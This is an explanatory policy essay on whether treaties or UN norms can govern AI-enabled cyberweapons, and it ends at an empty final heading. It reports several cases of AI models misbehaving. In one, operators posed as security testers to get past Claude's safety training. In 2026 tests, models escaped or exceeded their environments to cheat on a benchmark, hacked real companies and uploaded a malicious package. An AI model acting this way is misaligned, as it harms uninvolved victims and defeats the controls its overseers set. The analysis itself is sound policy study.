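# Whether AI-Enabled Cyberweapons Can Be Governed by Treaty or Norms, and Why Governments Have Hardly Tried

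## What AI-enabled cyberweapons are and what an agreement could limit

An AI-enabled cyberweapon is software that uses an AI model to plan or carry out an operation that breaks into, disrupts or damages another party's computer systems. The newest ones contain an AI agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to reach a goal. State-backed groups and criminals have both used AI models this way since 2025.

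No treaty limits cyberweapons. UN member states have endorsed voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, some governments have set up hotlines, and the United States restricts exports of some AI technology. Whether governments could agree on anything stronger for AI-enabled weapons is disputed, with positions ranging from a binding treaty to no arms control at all. The answer depends largely on what an agreement would restrict, which depends on how AI-enabled cyber operations work.

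### How a cyber operation works

Almost every operation starts from a weakness in the target, such as a programming mistake or a default password that nobody changed. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it, and an N-day if they have disclosed it but some users have not installed the fix. Zero-days get most of the attention, but a large share of real harm comes from N-days, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

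To break into a system, an attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not permit. Writing one has usually taken skill and time, and defenders have relied on that delay. With a working exploit, the attacker gains access to one machine, collects passwords and other credentials there, and uses them to reach other machines on the same network. The attacker carries out the operation's purpose only after these steps.

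International agreements set their limits at that last step. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running, while disruption stops or damages something, as the Stuxnet program did to Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. An intruder can also gain access in advance and hold it for use in a crisis, as US agencies have accused the China-linked group Volt Typhoon of doing in American infrastructure. Under the norms that UN members endorsed in 2015, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and hospitals, whose failure would endanger the public). The norms do not bar spying, and few governments would want them to. Access gained in advance does not fit well as either espionage or disruption. Until someone uses it, it looks much like espionage and differs in what the intruder intends to do later.

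### Which steps AI now performs

The most detailed public account of an AI agent doing this work is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group went after roughly 30 organisations, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The work divided roughly like this:

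| Step | What Claude did | What the human operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets, and posed as security testers to get past Claude's safety training |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Gave general direction |
| Finding a flaw, writing the exploit, getting in | One to four hours of work in Anthropic's example | Two to ten minutes, to review the findings and approve the attack |
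| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Two to six hours, including sorting the data by intelligence value | Five to twenty minutes, to approve what to take |
| Handover | Wrote up the whole operation as it went | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, and the 10 to 20 percent left to humans included every decision to escalate. Anthropic was also assessing its own product from its own records, and it could not see what the group did with other tools. The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

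*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of the case by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds two further limits. Outsiders do not know what the operation achieved, and the AI exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, rather than defeating good security. The analysis also makes clear that Claude could not have done this alone. The group built software around it to connect the stages, mostly from components that anyone can buy or download. Anthropic likewise found that the toolkit consisted overwhelmingly of open-source programs that security testers use every day. An arms-control inspector would therefore have found very little in the kit that could be identified as a weapon.

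### What changes in speed, scale, cost and skill

Before AI agents, how much hacking a state could do depended mainly on how many skilled people it had. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, operations today are often limited by the number of operators who can plan, execute and adapt a campaign in real time. A team can run only so many intrusions at once, so even a rich intelligence service has to choose its targets. AI agents loosen that limit because an operator can run more copies of them.

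Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), also writing for IAPS, describe the consequences. Preparing an operation against a well-protected target currently takes months, and agents could shorten this. One operator could pursue thousands of targets, with an attack tailored to each. As running a model gets cheaper, criminal groups could carry out operations that once needed a state's resources, and individuals could carry out those that once needed a criminal group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give most weight to autonomy. A conventional worm attacks every machine the same way, so one patch can stop it everywhere. Defenders lose that advantage against an agent that changes its approach at each step.

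Most of this is forecast, based on real but narrower measurements. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 removed data four times as quickly as the year before. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found in 2023 that AI systems could barely complete apprentice-level tasks. By spring 2026 the best models completed up to 73 percent of expert-level tasks, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. These spring results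 are now dated. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### How it became a policy question

State-sponsored hackers had used AI before the Chinese operation. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian state-sponsored hackers using a program called LAMEHUG, which queried a language model for its commands during the attack. In February 2026 researchers discovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had paired OpenAI's models with Claude. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe both cases. The Chinese operation differed from them in how little the humans had to do.

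On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model could find zero-days and build working exploits for every major operating system and web browser. The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it had always slowed attackers down, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who tested the model at Anthropic, were most concerned in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that it could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. Through Project Glasswing, the company first gave access to firms that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In June it added about 150 organisations in fifteen countries, as Csernatoni and Pawlak report. So a private company was deciding which organisations,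 in which countries, could have a capability with obvious military uses. In May OpenAI released a cybersecurity model only to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*, which also reported that Google had just caught hackers using AI against a previously unknown flaw.

AI models have also carried out intrusions that no human intended. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment and had entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity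 evaluations* (2026). In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the connection open. One model got into a real company's database. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. None of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions.

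On August 5 Meta also confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, though they reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

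These cases are not fully independent. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and at all three companies the trouble seems to have started with a misconfigured test. Only OpenAI's models had to break out to reach the internet. Misconfiguration explains how the other models reached it, but not what they did there. Anthropic at first judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it withdrew that judgment in September. After finding a fourth incident, from January 2026, and studying the first three more closely, it concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had been biased towards reading the evidence as showing that the internet was simulated. When its researchers recreated parts of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the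 time in one scenario. Two newer models behaved this way about 30 percent of the time.

The political response was mostly domestic. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. It treated the incidents as evidence of a gap in American regulation.

By autumn the concern had moved from laboratories to ordinary victims. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to easily obtained attack software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Japanese and US authorities also reported increases between September and December. Three weeks before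 the NCSC's report, British officials had said that experts were seeing a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may be compatible, since the earlier one was about new flaws and the later one was about old flaws that attackers were now reaching faster and more often.

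### The instruments available

Governments that wanted to limit any of this could choose among several kinds of instrument. A treaty is a written agreement that creates obligations under international law. A protocol adds to an existing treaty, and states can usually join it separately. A memorandum of understanding is also written, but it is normally a political commitment, not a legal one. The US and Chinese defence ministries signed one in 2014 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. A norm is a shared expectation of behaviour, whether written or unwritten. Confidence-building measures, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Export controls are national law, and a state can impose them on its own. In early July 2026, for example, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals'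 access to two of its models, which in effect switched them off for every customer, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reviews more than a century of arms control and concludes that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works. States used poison gas in the First World War despite a binding prohibition. An informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement on them. The paper argues that states complied mostly because they feared the other side would answer in kind. It cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. For cyber operations,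 the difficulty then becomes attribution, since a state can answer in kind only if it knows who attacked it.

### The four things an agreement could limit

An agreement can limit a weapon's development, possession, transfer or use. States have tried to limit all four for non-cyber weapons.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them, but does not restrict the underlying technology. A counterpart for AI would forbid states to build agents for attack. But defenders need the same abilities, because they look for flaws in their own software and write exploits to find out which flaws matter. The attack software that worried the NCSC in November began as a tool for authorised testing. A development ban would therefore have to define the banned agents by their purpose or by some feature that only attackers need, and it is not obvious that such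 a feature exists.

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026, limited possession by capping each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Counting copies makes little sense for software that anyone who holds it can duplicate in minutes, so a possession limit on AI-enabled cyberweapons would probably have to apply to something physical, such as the specialised chips that large models need.

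The informal Missile Technology Control Regime limits transfer. Its members restrict exports of certain missiles but do not stop one another from having them. Transfer is the only one of the four for which AI-enabled cyberweapons already have something comparable, in Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview and in the American directive. Such a limit lasts only as long as every developer with the capability is willing to hold it back. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the obvious way around it.

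Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the drafters based the rule on the weapon's intended purpose rather than on a limit to its power, which new technology would soon have made meaningless. A cyber rule could similarly forbid attacks on hospitals, for example, whatever software the attacker used. This would be close to the existing UN norms.

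In wartime, however, states have kept complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allow it against some targets and not others. Attempts to confine bombing to military targets failed, and so did the rules that required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them. A rule that protects hospitals and power grids but allows attacks on ministries and armies is of the less successful kind. The main exceptions in Lamberth and Scharre are the complicated US-Soviet treaties, which needed only two parties and regulated what each side built in peacetime.

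### Desirable and feasible

Lamberth and Scharre distinguish between whether states want a limit on a weapon and whether they could keep to one. Whether states want a limit depends on how the weapon's military value compares with what Lamberth and Scharre call its horribleness, which covers cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising relations between states. For example, nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical weapons, but states have come much closer to eliminating chemical weapons because those have little military value.

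AI-enabled cyberweapons do badly on this test. The 2025 operation showed a few people doing a large amount of intelligence work for a state, which is a strong reason to keep the capability. The reasons to give it up are weaker so far. None of the cases described above involved deaths, and most governments engage in espionage, the best-documented use. The best argument for restraint is probably that agents acting faster than officials can follow might turn a small intrusion into a crisis. That is still a prediction, and governments have usually needed stronger reasons to give up valuable weapons.

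In the same framework, feasibility has four parts: a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the ability of states to comply, a way to check that others comply, and a small enough number of countries that must agree. Dual use blurs the line, and whether anyone could check compliance is a hard enough question to need separate treatment. The number of countries depends on what the agreement covers, since few can train the strongest models but many can run a cheaper one.

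The ability to comply gets the least attention of the four, and the events of 2026 bear directly on it. States struggle to keep rules they can break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and mistakenly hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended within weeks. The test intrusions were similar mistakes. The companies had not meant to attack anyone, several learned what their models had done only months later, and a government whose networks were hit would have had no quick way to tell an accident from a deliberate operation. A state that had promised not to attack foreign networks could break its promise through a badly configured test.

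A weapon can also be easier to ban before armed forces come to rely on it, according to Lamberth and Scharre, who cite blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space as examples. When they wrote in 2023, states could still have banned AI-enabled cyberweapons this early. Since then, Russian and Chinese state-backed groups have used AI in real operations, so a ban now would require governments to give up something that at least two of them already use.

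## The case for applying existing law and voluntary norms

Most Western governments hold that international law already covers cyber operations, whatever tools a state uses, and that the voluntary UN norms supply much of the detail. On this view, a state that shuts off another country's electricity breaks the same rules whether an officer or an AI agent sent the commands. These governments are not asking for a new agreement on AI-enabled cyberweapons, because in their view the remaining task is to get states to apply the existing rules. Switzerland stated this position most directly in July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on state behaviour in cyberspace. Its delegate said that AI called for no new voluntary norms because the existing ones were not tied to any technology and were generally broad enough, according to the United Nations'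 *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

Existing rules about effects do not go out of date when the technology changes, and they apply now, while a treaty would take years to negotiate. A special rule for AI could also weaken the general ones. If governments agreed in 2028 that AI agents must not attack hospitals, a state whose agent had already attacked one could argue that no earlier rule had forbidden the attack. Small states with few diplomats have a further reason to rely on existing rules. Kiribati told the July session that "we should consolidate before we expand", because it feared that the new forum would spend its first years on points that states had already settled.

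### How states agreed on the rules

Russia first raised the subject at the UN in 1998, and the General Assembly assigned it to a series of small expert groups. Governments nominated the members, who met in private, usually for about two years, and issued a report only if all of them agreed. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, four groups issued reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. Meyer advises ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation that has followed the talks from the start.

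In the 2013 report, experts from fifteen countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. This was a substantial concession because the Charter bans the use of force. Two years later the next group of experts added eleven norms, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus. The norms describe what states "should" do, and the experts made clear that they did not intend the norms to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

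In 2017 the talks broke down over how the law applies. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war cover cyber operations, and that victims have a right to countermeasures. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer stop. Cuba's expert publicly refused, arguing that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russia and China reportedly objected too.

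The United States then proposed another expert group, Russia proposed a working group open to all members, and the General Assembly ran both at once. Both reached consensus in 2021, and the experts added guidance on what each norm means in practice. A second working group met until July 2025. According to Meyer, its final report reaffirmed that international law applies, left open how it applies, and added no norms. The report also noted a need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

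That report also set out the design of the Global Mechanism, which has no end date. It will hold annual plenaries and a review conference in the fifth year of each cycle, with two thematic groups for more detailed work. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that any one state can block a decision, because every decision needs consensus. It also warns that the new forum lacks the deadline of an expiring mandate, which was part of the reason earlier groups reached agreement. According to the paper, the forum will probably put existing norms into practice rather than write new ones.

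### What the norms would require of a state that uses an AI agent

States wrote the norms with human operators in mind, and EU Cyber Direct warns that AI's growing autonomy makes them harder to apply. The difficulty often lies in one or two words of a norm's text.

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. To comply, a government would have to tell its agent which systems are off limits. This is hard because each country decides for itself what is critical. Ghana has designated thirteen sectors, as its delegate told the July session. A hospital's server may also look like any other from inside a network, and it may share a data centre with a ministry. Even if ordered to spare real hospitals, the agent might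 attack one because it mistook real systems for simulated ones, as Claude models tended to in the 2026 test incidents.

A careful state would therefore require a person to approve any step that could disrupt a system. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign kept this kind of control over escalation. But a state that skipped this safeguard could cite the word "intentionally" to argue that it had not broken the norm.

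Under the norm on emergency response teams, the technical staff who handle a country's cyber incidents, states should not harm another country's teams or use their own for malicious activity abroad. An agent told to stay inside a network has a reason to disable the monitoring of whoever is hunting for it, which may well be the national response team. Its operator would have to explicitly forbid this. A national team defending its own country would also arguably violate the norm if it used an agent to trace an attack and the agent followed the trail to a foreign server and disabled it.

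States should also take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for digital products and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. A malicious package, like the one a Claude model uploaded during a test, reaches whoever downloads it, so a state would probably have to keep its agents off public software registries and update services altogether. It would also have to guard the agents themselves, since a thief could use a stolen copy against anyone.

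The norm on vulnerabilities is much weaker. Under it, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share information about remedies, but an intelligence service may still keep a flaw secret and exploit it. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide which flaws to disclose, under rules published in 2017. An AI agent that finds hundreds of flaws could swamp such a review. It would also strengthen the argument for disclosure, because a rival's agent may soon find the same flaws. But disclosing so many flaws would burden software providers. Switzerland told the July session that current models already overwhelm many of them, especially the maintainers of open-source programs. Responsible reporting may come to require sending a tested fix with each flaw.

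Under the norm on territory, even states that deploy no agents should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Attackers often work through rented servers and hijacked household devices in third countries, so an agent's route may cross several uninvolved states. Under the 2021 guidance, governments are expected to take reasonable steps once they learn of such an act, but not to monitor everything on their territory. But an agent can finish its work in hours. AI companies can take months to notice what their own models did, as in the test incidents, and governments are unlikely to find out sooner.

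### When an agent disables a hospital

Suppose that in peacetime an intelligence service sends an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network, with orders to copy documents and damage nothing. The ministry shares a hosting provider with a hospital. The agent crosses into the hospital's systems and deletes files to cover its tracks, and the hospital has to close its emergency department for a week.

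The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the rules of state responsibility in 2001, and international courts treat many of them as customary law. A state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the easier condition to meet here. An intelligence service is an organ of the state, and under Article 7 a state answers for its organs' official acts even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The commission had people and institutions in mind, not software, but a state could not escape responsibility by arguing that Article 7 doesn't cover an AI agent that exceeded its orders. If the agent is only a tool, launching it was the service's own act, and the state answers for the result much as it would for a missile that strayed.

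Contractors complicate this because a state answers for a private company under Article 8 only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required effective control over the operation in which the violations occurred. A government that hired a firm to copy documents could say it never directed the firm's agent into a hospital. The European Union says such arrangements already exist. *EU Statement* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, during the July session, accuses Russia's security services of contracting companies for vulnerability research and malware development. The EU wants states to answer for such proxies under the law of state responsibility.

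It is harder to say which obligation the state has breached, and supporters of existing law disagree about it. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the rule in question. France and Germany are among the governments that treat sovereignty as a separate rule, which a cyber operation can break by disabling systems in another country. On that view, the hospital's government probably has a claim even if nobody meant any harm. Since 2018 Britain has denied that such a rule exists for cyber operations, and it relies more on the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. Intervention involves coercion, and a service whose agent deleted files against orders was not trying to coerce anyone. On the British view, the accident might therefore break no binding rule unless it amounted to a use of force.

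The UN Charter bans the use of force without defining it. Many governments that have published a view compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack. If patients died because the emergency department closed, the operation would be a use of force or close to one, but a week of paper records probably would not be enough. Tonga's hospitals went back to pen and paper in June 2025 after ransomware encrypted the whole population's medical records, according to its delegate in the United Nations transcript for July 21. Tonga attributed that attack to a criminal group, so nobody had to decide whether one state had used force against another.

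A military response in self-defence requires an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserved for the gravest uses of force in the Nicaragua case. In a 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, the court looked for evidence that Iran had specifically aimed at American ships. This suggests that an accident would not justify a military response. The United States, however, holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

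The hospital would have had clearer protection if the two countries had been at war. The Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on hospitals, and the laws of war require armed forces to take precautions to spare civilians. A commander who had never tested whether the agent could recognise a hospital would struggle to show that they had taken such precautions. The Red Cross told the July session that it feared indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation as states build AI into their cyber operations. Pakistan asked for clear commitments that healthcare, energy and water would be off limits in peace as well as war, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. Governments could also narrow the gap in peacetime protection without negotiations if each declared in its published legal position that disabling a hospital is unlawful even when unintended.

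A victim that cannot prove who sent the agent may still have a claim against the country from which it operated. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, but did not find that Albania had laid them. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state. At the July session, the African Group listed due diligence among the legal principles it supports. France and the Netherlands also treat it as binding in cyberspace. Britain has said state practice does not yet establish such a rule, and points out that states have so far written the idea into a voluntary norm.

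If the hospital's government can establish a breach, the responsible state must stop the operation and make reparation. It can stop the operation only if the operators can recall the agent. Force majeure, the excuse for events beyond a state's control, would probably fail, because a state cannot use it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. The victim state could take proportionate countermeasures, but it would first have to know what had happened.

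### What states said about AI in July 2026

Delegates discussed threats on July 20 and 21. On the second day OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face.

Nearly every speaker who discussed AI agreed that it makes attacks faster and cheaper, or lets less skilled people carry them out, but they disagreed about what the forum should do. The United States wanted states to implement the eleven norms, and its delegate called a binding agreement "impossible" as long as some members were attacking others. Estonia and New Zealand did not want the forum to duplicate other UN talks on AI governance, though both thought it should study how AI affects cyber security. France went further and asked the thematic groups to examine how the norms apply to advanced models. It also warned of a divide between countries with access to such models and those without, which Algeria feared would become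 a divide in security as well.

Some governments wanted more than the existing rules. Türkiye proposed voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying the most capable models, limits on access to sensitive capabilities, and a system for sharing information about AI-enabled incidents. Armenia said states could add norms over time. China called for global standards for testing large models and objected to leaving the matter to companies and small groups of countries. Russia and Cuba pressed for legally binding agreements. Russia's delegation made these agreements a priority, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks.

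Most of these speakers treated AI as something that attackers use. Few addressed a government's obligations when it deploys an AI agent itself, though Switzerland came close by asking the forum to consider how states can use AI responsibly under existing law. This gap weakens the Western position. Governments that say the current rules are sufficient have not explained how they apply those rules to their own agents, so other states have little evidence beyond that assurance.

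The thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026, could start on this. One group, guided by Australia and Egypt, will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. AI clearly falls within that topic, but so do many other technologies. The other group, under Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic capacities that countries need to protect critical infrastructure and apply the norms.

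Both groups are informal and can draft recommendations, but adopting them takes consensus in the plenary. The groups may also lack expertise. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the forum, where a single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Governments have not settled whether the thematic groups may hear from a wider range of experts. This matters for AI because the fullest public accounts of what AI agents do inside a network have come from the companies that build them.

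### Why small groups may do more than a treaty

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had recently served as a legal adviser at the US National Security Council, predicted much of this three years earlier. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) argued that comparisons with nuclear arms control are deeply flawed and that the history of hostile cyber operations is a better guide. That history suggests that, without an international crisis, states will find it very hard to agree globally on which uses of AI in national security are acceptable. Deeks expected countries to develop norms mostly on their own at first, with some discussion among close allies. Like-minded governments would build tools that fit their own values, and use sanctions, criminal prosecution, espionage and covert action against adversaries they thought were misusing theirs.

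Events since then mostly fit the prediction. In July 2026 Britain and the EU imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions, targeting Russian intelligence officers and associated criminal networks. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on the risks from the most capable AI models. France and Britain were leading talks outside the UN on voluntary guidelines for companies that sell hacking tools.

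Small groups can move quickly because they leave out the states that would object. Those states are often the ones whose behaviour the group most wants to change, and they have no reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Brazil made a similar complaint in July, warning against keeping such discussions in the "echo chambers of our like-minded groups". Deeks also made an exception for a crisis, and a serious accident with an AI agent might be the kind of event that makes a wider agreement possible.

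The same reasoning may extend beyond cyber operations. UNIDIR's September 2026 study *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) covers lessons from the cyber norms for talks on military AI, including lessons on accountability and confidence-building. An AI agent that breaks into networks for an army belongs to both subjects. If governments develop separate rules for each, they will have to decide which apply to it.

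### Norms without penalties

Critics say that states can break a voluntary norm without penalty. Meyer, who supports the norms, concedes that states have often ignored them, citing the malware that governments plant in one another's power grids and water systems. Whether the norms have restrained anyone at all is a separate question that depends on the record of particular agreements. AI agents add to the problem by making violations cheaper to carry out and by giving the violator a new excuse, that it never told the agent to do it.

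Supporters reply that binding law applies alongside the norms. The delegate of the Bahamas told the July session that voluntary norms serve binding legal obligations and do not replace them. A state that shuts down a power grid may break the Charter as well as a norm, and the victim's rights under international law do not depend on the norm. This reply is stronger for deliberate, destructive attacks than for the accidental shutdown of a hospital, where the binding law is in dispute and the norm covers only intentional damage.

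Supporters also point out that penalties do not require a treaty. In July 2026 Britain backed a public statement blaming Russian intelligence for an attempted attack on Poland's energy infrastructure. Britain said the attack could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. The EU cited the norms when it explained its latest sanctions. The norms gave governments an agreed standard that they could accuse Russia of breaking. But Russia denied everything and said its accusers had offered no evidence, and no neutral body exists to decide between them. Sanctions also come mainly from states strong enough to impose them, and they rarely fall on allies. Iran complained at the same session that the United States and Israel invoke the norms while attacking its infrastructure.

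As a partial remedy, ICT4Peace has proposed that states regularly review one another's compliance with the norms, as they already review human rights records in the UN's Human Rights Council. Oman made a similar suggestion in July, for a tool to assess whether states are following the norms. Peer review carries no penalty, but governments would have to answer questions in public, possibly including how they control their AI agents. The Global Mechanism could adopt it only if every member agreed, including those that others accuse of breaking the norms.

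## The case for a binding treaty

The usual remedy for a norm without penalties is a treaty. Two groups want one for cyber operations, but they disagree about what it should cover. Russia and several states close to it have asked since 1998 for rules on "information security", a term that covers what people publish as well as attacks on computers. Some Western scholars, former officials and companies want a narrower treaty to protect power grids, hospitals and other civilian systems. Most of the argument at the UN has been about Russia's version.

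### What Russia has asked for

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about "information weapons" and compared their possible effects to those of weapons of mass destruction. His letter included a draft resolution that raised the idea of banning the most dangerous ones. That December the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a much milder text that invited governments to submit their views on information security and on whether the world needed common principles.

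In 2011, Russia published a full draft of a Convention on International Information Security. States that joined would have limited the spread of information weapons, given up doctrines that might provoke "information war", and stopped using information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs. It would have bound only states and relied on consultation and the peaceful settlement of disputes, with no inspectors.

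Western governments objected mainly to the definitions in the 2011 draft. It defined information war to include not only damage to computer systems but also psychological campaigns to destabilise a society and its government. Suppose a foreign website reports fraud in a Russian election. The report damages no computer, so it falls outside what Western governments call cybersecurity. Under the draft, Russia could have called it part of an information war and demanded that the host country stop it. The draft protected access to information but let governments restrict that access for national and public security. Western governments saw this as a legal basis for censorship across borders.

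In 2023 Russia submitted an outline for a UN convention on the same subject, co-sponsored by Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The emphasis on sovereignty remains. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), an article on the July 2026 session of the UN forum, reports the official view that the gravest danger comes from using technology to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs. The Russian association NAIIS told a preparatory meeting that month that the forum's most important function was to move states towards new binding obligations, which should draw on the convention outline. It argued that such obligations could also help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software.

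Russia's best argument for a treaty is that every country could take part. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role in discussing these rules, and objected to closed formats that leave countries out, according to Life.ru's *Правила для ИИ и безопасность в сети* (2026). The small Western-led groups do leave countries out. A treaty open to everyone would give Tonga the same legal rights as the United States. But it would help less if Russia, its main sponsor, ignored it. Several European governments accuse Russian intelligence of attacking Poland's energy infrastructure while Russian diplomats were asking for binding rules.

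### Where China stands

China's position is close to Russia's but not the same. In 2011 the two countries, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, sent the UN a code of conduct, which they revised in 2015. States that accepted the code would have helped curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or undermines other countries' stability. China therefore shares Russia's broad idea of information security. But the code was voluntary, and China did not co-sponsor the 2023 convention outline.

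China accepts binding rules among friendly governments. It joined a 2009 agreement on information security within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes Russia and several Central Asian states, and it signed a separate agreement with Russia in 2015. At the global level, China has left open the possibility of new legal instruments without committing to Russia's text. On AI, it asked in July 2026 for common standards for testing large models, which would not restrict its own intelligence services.

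Some evidence suggests that China might accept a bilateral agreement with the United States. A RAND study based on interviews with Chinese and American experts, cited in the magazine Responsible Statecraft, found some room for one. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019) proposed that the two sides discuss rules against attacking critical infrastructure and against operations like Stuxnet and the American effort to disable North Korean missile launches. Neither source gives an official Chinese position, and the United States would have trouble accepting a ban on the kind of operation it has used against nuclear and missile programmes.

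### Proposals from outside governments

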